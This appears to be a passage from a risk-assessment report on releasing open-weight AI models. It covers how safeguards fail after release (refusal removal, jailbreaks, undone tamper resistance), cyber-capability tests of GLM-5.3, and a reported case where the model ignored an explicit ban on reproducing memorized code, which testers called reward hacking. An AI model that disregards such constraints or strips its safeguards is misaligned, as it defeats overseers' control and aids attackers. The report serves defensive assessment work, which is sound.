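| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use bypasses that others have published | A model they could not have altered themselves |
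| Skilled developers | Fine-tune a model on a single server with public tools | Altered versions of models too large for them to train |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agent software around it | Mostly time |
| Well-resourced actors | Work on the scale of a developer, with their own data | Very little |

Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise. But they also warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. These claims are consistent if the first is about making an altered model and the second is about using one. Once one group has published an altered model, others can use it without repeating the difficult work, and nobody can recall it.

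The number of capable groups therefore matters mainly through the chance that at least one of them publishes:

**Chance of a republished copy = 1 − (1 − chance for each group)^(number of groups)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 groups could alter a model and each has a 5% chance of publishing its version within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 87%. If another 5,000 people could run the altered model but not make it, the expected number of groups and people with access is 40 + 0.87 × 5,000, or about 4,400. An assessor who counted only the groups able to alter the model would get 40. The calculation treats the groups' decisions as independent, but one publication may inspire others or make them unnecessary.

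People already republish modified models on a large scale. *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage models for others. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen in summer 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 凤凰网 puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November. Hugging Face ranked Unsloth third among sources of derivatives of all kinds, after Qwen and Google. Nearly all this work is presumably harmless, but it has accustomed ordinary users to getting models in a form that suits their machines.

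The number of derivatives is a poor guide to the number of users. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models of known size, those above 100 billion parameters account for 1% of downloads, and those below 1 billion account for 83%. These figures support Tse and colleagues' view that few people run frontier open models themselves. But download counts understate how widely people use large models, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

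An estimate of what ordinary users can do should start from the best altered copy of the model in circulation, and the assessor needs to look for new copies after the model's release. Even with that copy, a user planning an attack would still have to choose a target, recognise when the model is wrong and, for a biological weapon, do the laboratory work.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Low prices also let an attacker make up for a model's unreliability by running it repeatedly. Kimi K3, for example, finished the 32-step range in one of ten runs for UK AISI and CAISI. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), and 22 runs give about 90%.

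Running Kimi K3 22 times should cost only about $1,100. Its list prices are 60% of Opus 4.6's for both input and output, so a run should cost about $51 if it uses tokens in the same proportions and gets the same discount for reread text.

However, one success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%, and the answer is very different at each end.

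| True chance per run | Success within ten runs | Runs for a 90% chance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 770 | $39,000 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 | $1,100 |
| 45% | 99.7% | 4 | $200 |

A well-funded gang could pay even the highest of these bills, but it may not be able to fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. The simulated network had no defenders. It also contained a path put there for the attacker to find, and the model started inside the network.

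Suppose that each failed attempt on a real network has some chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

**p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)**

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. With p at 10% and d at 50%, the campaign succeeds 18% of the time. If defenders catch one failure in ten, so that d drops to 10%, it succeeds 53% of the time. Better detection can therefore limit the value of cheap computation in a way that higher prices cannot.

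This limit protects a particular target, but a gang that will take any victim can move to another company after each failure. If it attacked 22 companies as weakly defended as the simulated one, and the 10% rate held for each, it could expect about two successes even if each failure shut it out of that company. It would first need a way into each network, and Kimi K3's result doesn't measure how hard that would be.

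## Deciding which safeguards still count after release

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids the provider's safeguards and can train the model to stop refusing requests. Before a developer releases the weights of a model that was acceptable as a service, an assessor has to reassess how much each safeguard would still reduce risk.

| Safeguard | What remains after publication | Main evidence |
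|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Nothing against someone who runs the model privately | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Whatever hosting companies choose to do | The developer has no logs |
| Account bans | Little, since a banned customer can change hosts | Seven providers offered Kimi K3 at release |
| Identity checks | Only those that hosts and download sites impose | Anyone can pass on a copy |
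| Withdrawal | An obstacle for casual users | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Some protection against careless users | OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually a small amount of extra work for the attacker | Outside testers undo it within several hundred training steps |
| Data filtering | Probably the most, for specialised knowledge | Filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps |

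### Safeguards that depend on the provider

According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies in joint guidance that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Whoever runs the model may then have to supply safeguards, which a hospital has good reasons to do but an attacker does not.

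A developer can still publish a classifier alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues think this helps prevent accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives other companies something to build on, although anyone with the weights can bypass it.

After a model's weights are released, hosting companies and download sites can take over some of the identity checks and monitoring. These safeguards should slightly lower the risk estimate for novices, who mostly depend on hosts. But a blocked customer will look for a host that doesn't check, so the least careful host matters more than the average one.

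The developer can also look for misuse indirectly by studying abuse of comparable closed services and tracking altered copies of the model on public sites, as Tse and colleagues suggest. This can improve estimates of how many people try to misuse a model, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Watermarks in the weights could help investigators trace a model after an incident, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

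### What refusals are worth: the tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that refusals can be uneven even before anyone alters the weights. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious cyber requests, covering activities such as developing attack code, sabotage and evading defences, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its refusals) and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

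CAISI tested models on ten exploit-development tasks, counting how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or its safeguards blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks require offensive skill but are not framed as openly malicious. Attackers can also leave out their malicious purpose, so refusals that depend on it mainly stop people who state it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. It tested the American models with their classifiers on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without classifiers, as they would run on a private server. The gap therefore reflects what users encounter in practice, but it does not show how much worse Z.ai's refusal training is.

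CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it tested only with prompts, and someone with the weights can also remove the refusals. If a model complied with 10% of harmful requests in such a test, a determined user could get answers to at least 10% of them and perhaps nearly all.

People with fewer resources than OpenAI can also remove refusals. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that people sometimes weaken it by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An assessor should therefore not count refusals as a safeguard against anyone who can alter the model or download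 an altered copy.

Some trained protections should last longer after release because users want them. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. Users have no reason to remove this resistance to hijacking, though fine-tuning might still damage it.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

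Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, where an attacker can unlock it. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw everything. For the others, the researchers removed text related to biological threats in one of two ways:

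- The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This was about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the more specialised text used at the end.
- The weak filter treated the main text in the same way, but a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in the final part and kept the harmless ones. It removed about 5% of that part.

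Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Both filters removed a lot of harmless biology material, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The original set is a poor test, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

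The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still scored low, and they withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biological knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

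O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $170 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Getting good training text may be harder. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They don't know how good the text would have to be, so this barrier is plausible but unmeasured.

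Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were trained further and then given the abstract.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. A model that knows no virology, for example, might not recognise which paper it needs.

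### Why halving the biology data in gpt-oss changed little

OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two performed similarly in general science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the halving had worked. But after the team trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini.

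The amount of text removed is probably the main reason for the difference between the studies. A fact usually appears in many documents, and halving them leaves plenty of copies. If a filter removes each document independently, the chance that it removes every copy of a fact is:

**Chance that no copy remains = (share of documents removed)^(number of documents containing the fact)**

| Documents containing the fact | Half removed | 99% removed |
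|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 37% |

Models often need to see a fact several times to learn it, so these figures understate what filtering achieves. They still show why halving does so little, and why even a very good filter works poorly on common knowledge.

The studies also differ in method. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training text, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in other ways. WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall, whereas OpenAI's biology tests include troubleshooting, where good reasoning may make up for missing facts.

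Evidence so far suggests that filtering training data works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this trend, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found it too, in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences without viral proteins. The token-level study warns that the trend might reverse in very capable models, which could learn from the few samples that filtering misses. It calls for tests above 7 billion parameters, a size that today's large open models exceed by a factor of a hundred or more.

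A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is worth very little on its own. An assessor needs to know what share of the relevant text the developer removed, and how the model performed after someone tried to teach it the subject again. Wallace and colleagues think their result may mean that attackers would gain little from more biology text, but they concede that restoring the hazardous documents might help attackers. An assessor should not treat the result as reassuring until someone has tested whether restoring those documents helps.

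### Why cyber skills are harder to filter out

The facts needed for a biological weapon come from a fairly small and specialised literature. Hacking depends much more on programming, persistence and knowledge of ordinary networks, and a model learns these from the same text that makes it useful for software work. A description of a security flaw also teaches defenders how to fix it. Casper and colleagues list data filtering for such closely linked skills as an open question.

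The token-level study notes that its classifier removes text about a dangerous subject, while the ideal filter would remove only text that improves a dangerous ability. In virology, these two kinds of text overlap a good deal. In cybersecurity, much of the relevant ability comes from text that isn't about attacks, and developers can strengthen that ability later through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

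Filtering also does little to change a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Until somebody shows otherwise, an assessor should assume that filtering does not reduce cyber risk.

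### Tamper-resistant training and the 16 open problems

Developers can also try to train a model to resist later changes. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, while others, known as unlearning, try to erase dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that very little further training can bring it back.

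Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* also call for caution, because the researchers who built those models ran the attacks themselves.

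Published results are hard to compare because each study chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. An assessor should give more weight to a defence that has survived such a test than to one that only its inventors have attacked.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. They also checked which techniques developers reported in the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, each from a different developer.

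| Area | Unsolved problems | Developers who mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to scale it; how abilities emerge from harmless data | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Durable unlearning; editing a model's beliefs safely; resisting harmful information from searches | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Rigorous benchmarks; choosing worst-case changes; finding the best attacks and defences; testing thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
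| Staged deployment | Protecting the withheld part of a split model; making split models affordable; hardware locks and encryption | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | Durable watermarks; identifying a model's ancestors; proving how a developer trained it | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a technique without reporting it, so these counts reflect disclosure more than practice. An assessor can't credit an undocumented safeguard, so it counts much the same as a missing one.

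### Closed models can be jailbroken too

Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too, so it would be unfair to compare an open model with a closed one that nobody can misuse. Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, and O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to reduce successful attacks without stopping all of them. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service.

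Safeguards on closed and open-weight models fail in different ways. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can block it and ban the people who used it, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones and risks exposure each time. A person who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model never has to do it again. Closed models therefore keep a real advantage even if their safeguards fail fairly often, but the advantage shrinks if the provider is slow to notice the failures.

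The gpt-oss study's version of o3 without refusals is a sensible upper limit on what an attacker could get from a closed model. Using it to compare the risks of open and closed release favours open release, because the comparison assumes that the attacker gets past every safeguard and that OpenAI never intervenes.

### Writing down the residual risk

The estimate should start with the expected harm from each kind of actor if the model had no safeguards. The assessor can then discount each safeguard in two steps:

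**Residual risk = risk without safeguards × (1 − e × d)**

Here, e is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes while it works, and d is the chance that it still works when this kind of actor uses the model. Tests of the original model can help estimate e, but only tampering tests and evidence about the actors can help estimate d. The values below are invented.

| Safeguard and actor | e | d | Risk remaining |
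|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on a closed service, criminal gang | 90% | 80% | 28% |
| Refusals in published weights, criminal gang | 90% | 5% | 96% |
| Refusals in published weights, novices after a year | 90% | 13% | 88% |
| Filtered biology data in published weights, novices | 50% | 70% | 65% |

The 13% for novices is the chance that none of the 40 groups in the earlier example would publish an altered copy within a year. There was an 87% chance that at least one would, and we assume that novices would then use that copy. Refusals may therefore give novices' potential victims useful protection in the first weeks after release but very little later.

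When a model has two safeguards, it is safer to credit only the stronger one unless somebody has attacked them together. If refusals and tamper-resistant training each removed 80% of the risk independently, only 4% would remain. But the same round of further training may defeat both, and then the whole risk returns.

Tse and colleagues want developers to report the wider uncertainty in these estimates for open-weight models. In the filtering example, if d could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the remaining risk is between 55% and 85%, and reporting only 65% would suggest far more certainty than there is. OpenAI accepts in the gpt-oss model card that an assessment should test the changes an attacker could feasibly make. If the decision to release the weights depends on where the remaining risk falls in that range, the developer should run those tests first.

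## Assessing cyber misuse, with GLM-5.3 as a worked case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model defensively (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that did about as well as Mythos Preview on a demanding hacking test.

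Anthropic's main worry was exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to make the program do what an attacker wants. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than earlier models. It noted that the improvement was easy to miss at first because scores on several of the cyber benchmarks in use were close to the maximum.

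### The preparation window

If a developer restricts a strong closed model to defenders, the defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This preparation window lasts until an open-weight model with the same ability appears. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic wants AI developers, software companies, governments and open-source maintainers to patch problems before users of the next generation of models find them. AISI also urges organisations to act while only closed systems have the newest capabilities, based on its measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

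Finding a flaw is only the first step, so the head start for any one flaw is shorter than the lag:

**Time to spare = lag − (time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time for users to install the fix)**

Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Suppose a browser maker needs 45 days to find a flaw, 30 to fix it and 20 to update most users. It would finish with 48 days to spare. If a manufacturer of network equipment needed 45, 90 and 120 days for the same steps, it would not finish updating most customers until 112 days after the weights were published, leaving customers exposed in the meantime.

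Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure measures only the first step in the formula. To credit the window with reducing risk, an assessor also needs to know how many of those flaws had fixes by late August and how many users had installed them.

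The head start also goes only to those the developer admits. A small software project outside Glasswing got none from Mythos Preview unless a participant happened to examine its code.

### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and offered it as a service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

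GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. According to Z.ai's model card, every improvement came from post-training, and as Z.ai did more of it, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". An assessor who relied on GLM-5.2's results would have been badly wrong within two months, with no new pre-training run to warn them.

Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, report that Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so most of the protection ended when Z.ai released them after two weeks. That delay gave Z.ai a chance to see how people used the model before it gave up control, and lengthened the preparation window from 129 days to 143.

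Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. The table shows Z.ai's results, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and describes what each benchmark measures.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws from a short description | 84.5% | 83.8% |
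| ExploitBench | Build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with partial credit | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Build working exploits | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

The 0.7-point lead on CyberGym means little because it is well within the margin of error for a test of about 1,500 tasks. Both models may also be approaching the test's limit, as earlier models did on the benchmarks that Epoch AI criticised. GLM-5.3 was far behind on the two tests that require an exploit. These figures come from Z.ai, which was promoting the model and had no reason to exaggerate that gap.

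Z.ai also announced that its work had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports, based on the public register on 18 August, that Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, so outsiders could examine about 2%. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, and two university laboratories and the security firm NSFOCUS another 30%. noze concludes that the total reflects a disclosure programme more than a model. The same caution applies to Glasswing's 10,000, since skilled people worked with Mythos Preview to find them.

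### Anthropic's tests and the margin of error

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. This measure gives no partial credit, so the results are much lower than Z.ai's 54.4% and not directly comparable with it.

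The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. To see whether the gap of 1.5 percentage points means anything, an assessor can calculate its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce between two equally good models:

**Standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)**

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n is the number of attempts per model. With 410 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. More than half the time, two equally good models would differ by at least 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 6.1-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3.1-point lead for GLM-5.3.

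This calculation treats all 410 attempts as independent, which they are not. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts work out at ten per flaw. A model that succeeds once on a flaw is more likely to succeed on it again, and the later attempts therefore provide less new information. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

**Equivalent independent attempts = 410 ÷ (1 + 9 × ρ)**

The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes of the ten attempts at one flaw are. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The 9 is the number of attempts at each flaw after the first. The values of ρ below are assumptions.

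| ρ | Equivalent independent attempts per model | 95% margin around the 1.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.2 | 146 | ±7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 75 | ±10.8 points |

Both models worked on the same flaws, so comparing their results flaw by flaw could recover some of the lost precision. A real difference would still be hard to find in these numbers.

The results show that GLM-5.3 is in the same range as Mythos Preview, but not that the two models are equal. Even on the most favourable assumption, Mythos Preview could be 6 points better, which would mean about 50% more successes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0%, and chance cannot explain a difference between 50 successes and none.

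Anthropic also used an internal benchmark of 100 tasks in which the model has to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on none. The test is too small to show much about which model is stronger. If each model had one try per task and two equally good models had four successes in total, one of them would get all four about one time in eight. The ExploitBench result is much better evidence that GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2.

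### What experts did with the model

Benchmark scores don't account for the person using the model, so Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated environments. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's time. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

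Another researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of the researcher's attention.

For most organisations this second result matters more. A published software fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and until recently it took scarce expertise to turn that knowledge into an exploit. If a cheap model can do it overnight, an organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed for nearly the whole month. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for this reason. Every fix that Glasswing produced protects the organisations that install it, but could also help attackers exploit the flaw in systems that haven't been updated.

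These sessions show what experts can do with the model, but they don't measure uplift for anyone else. Anthropic's researchers knew which flaws to choose and could tell a working exploit from a plausible failure. A task that takes twenty minutes of an expert's attention may take a novice weeks, or the novice may never finish it. Measuring uplift across skill levels would require people with different levels of skill to attempt the same tasks with and without the model.

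Anthropic's researchers also removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply, without much loss of general ability.

### Why these results fit a four-month lag

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. According to Kumari, it found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then, and about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of CAISI's cyber benchmarks. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, though it may sound more reassuring.

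Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 4.2 months before Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a service and 4.7 months before Z.ai published the weights. Four months before those two August dates, in mid to late April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the frontier models. A model that matches Mythos Preview in August is therefore about four months behind the frontier.

Z.ai's partial-credit score on ExploitBench supports the same conclusion. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which falls between the 41% for GPT-5.5 and the 57% for Mythos Preview that CAISI had measured in July. Z.ai and CAISI used different software, so the ranking is more reliable than the gaps between the scores. By August the leading model was Mythos 5, with 78.0%, so calling GLM-5.3 "as good as Mythos" was fair only if "Mythos" meant Mythos Preview.

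AISI had warned in July that its four-month estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat April's jump. GLM-5.3 repeated it in exploit-building in less than five months. A planner who had assumed a four-month lag would have been roughly right, but GLM-5.3 needed an unusually large gain from post-training to do it that quickly. Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, had given reason to expect a much longer wait.

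The lag also does not reflect differences in who can use each model. Kumari points out that some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. For an attacker who could not pass such vetting, GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable cyber model available, however far it was behind the frontier.

### Irregular's multi-stage attacks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program or machine. Most of the harm in a ransomware attack comes later, when the attacker moves through the network and reaches valuable data. Irregular, the security firm that had worked with AISI on token budgets, tested this with 13 simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before.

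GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network when needed, and repaired its own scripts. It refused none of the tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the previous model, GLM-5.2, completed no scenario of this kind.

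The leading closed models did much better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios were not identical, but if they had been equally hard, a gap as wide as the one between GLM-5.3's three of 13 and GPT-6 Astra's nine of ten would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

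Irregular had first seen the same kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 now roughly matches GPT-5.2, the lag on long attacks is about eight months, twice CAISI's overall figure. This estimate rests on very few scenarios, but it fits AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, where the lag was also longer on the simulated network than on short tasks.

A count of scenarios completed "at least once" leaves out the success rate per attempt, which matters most to an attacker with a single target.

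### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. The model had probably seen many of these programs in training. If it remembers the original code, it can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. Irregular reviewed the records of successful runs and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them. It gave the model its first clue in some of these runs and only confirmed what the model had already found in others.

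This makes the score a poor estimate of how well GLM-5.3 would find unknown flaws. In a real search, the flaw is usually part of the published code, so there is no clean version to remember. Cutting off internet access does not help, because the memory is in the weights. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's score relative to theirs. CyberGym may have a similar weakness, since it is built on known flaws.

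In another test, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model reaches the expected result by bypassing a constraint essential to the task.

This behaviour matters for defenders as well as testers. A company that asks a model to test one server and leave another alone needs it to follow that restriction, and Irregular advises organisations to check that it does before giving it wider access. An attacker may care less about such violations, though a model that ignores instructions to avoid detection could expose the attack.

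### The evaluators' interests

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells only closed models, and was considering a stock-market listing when it published its tests. It also wants governments to test models such as GLM-5.3 independently, and has argued for slower frontier development. A finding that an open rival is dangerous and poorly protected supports both its commercial interests and its policy positions.

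Z.ai had the opposite commercial interest but a similar reason to call its model powerful. Baptista and Chen report that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Irregular sells AI security expertise and benefits from concern about the subject. CAISI is part of the American government, which is competing with China over AI. Three of the four gained something if GLM-5.3 looked strong, so their agreement that it is strong is weaker evidence than it first appears.

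There are still good reasons to accept the main result. Z.ai would have wanted to advertise a strong model, but its figures show GLM-5.3 well behind the newest closed model at exploits. Anthropic's comparison suggests that others could match its own Mythos Preview within five months, which is unflattering to its product. CAISI used different tests and found a compatible lag. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, had already found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber tasks.

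Outsiders with enough hardware can check the GLM-5.3 results in Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison, but only those Anthropic admits can check the Mythos Preview results. Anthropic's claim about safeguards deserves the most caution. Fasano and colleagues report that the methods that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic was testing its own product against attacks it chose, so the result cannot show that every other attack would fail.

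### Defenders' use of open models

Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on closed models hindered the work. During an incident a company cannot wait days for a provider to approve an exception, and an investigator may not be allowed to send stolen data or internal logs to an outside service. An open-weight model on the company's own servers needs no such approval and keeps the data in-house.

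This case supports releasing GLM-5.2 more than releasing GLM-5.3. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code without refusing, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that even though it could not build a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Defenders sometimes also need the newer model's ability to build exploits, because maintainers fix a flaw faster when someone proves that it is exploitable.

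The security company NSFOCUS reports that its system solved 95.0% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks with GLM-5.3, compared with the 84.5% reported by the model's developer, Z.ai. With the older GLM-5.2, NSFOCUS reports 93.6%. If the tests are comparable, NSFOCUS's software added about 10 points, while upgrading the model added little more than one. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, on a benchmark where memorization may raise scores. Still, it suggests that good software around a model greatly helps a skilled team, and skilled attackers could write such software too.

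An attacker needs one flaw that works against one victim, while a defender has to find most of the flaws, fix them and persuade users to update. But each fix protects every user who installs it, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each new flaw. Open models therefore probably help defenders most where updates are automatic, as in browsers, and attackers most where devices go unpatched for years.

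### Evidence of real attacks

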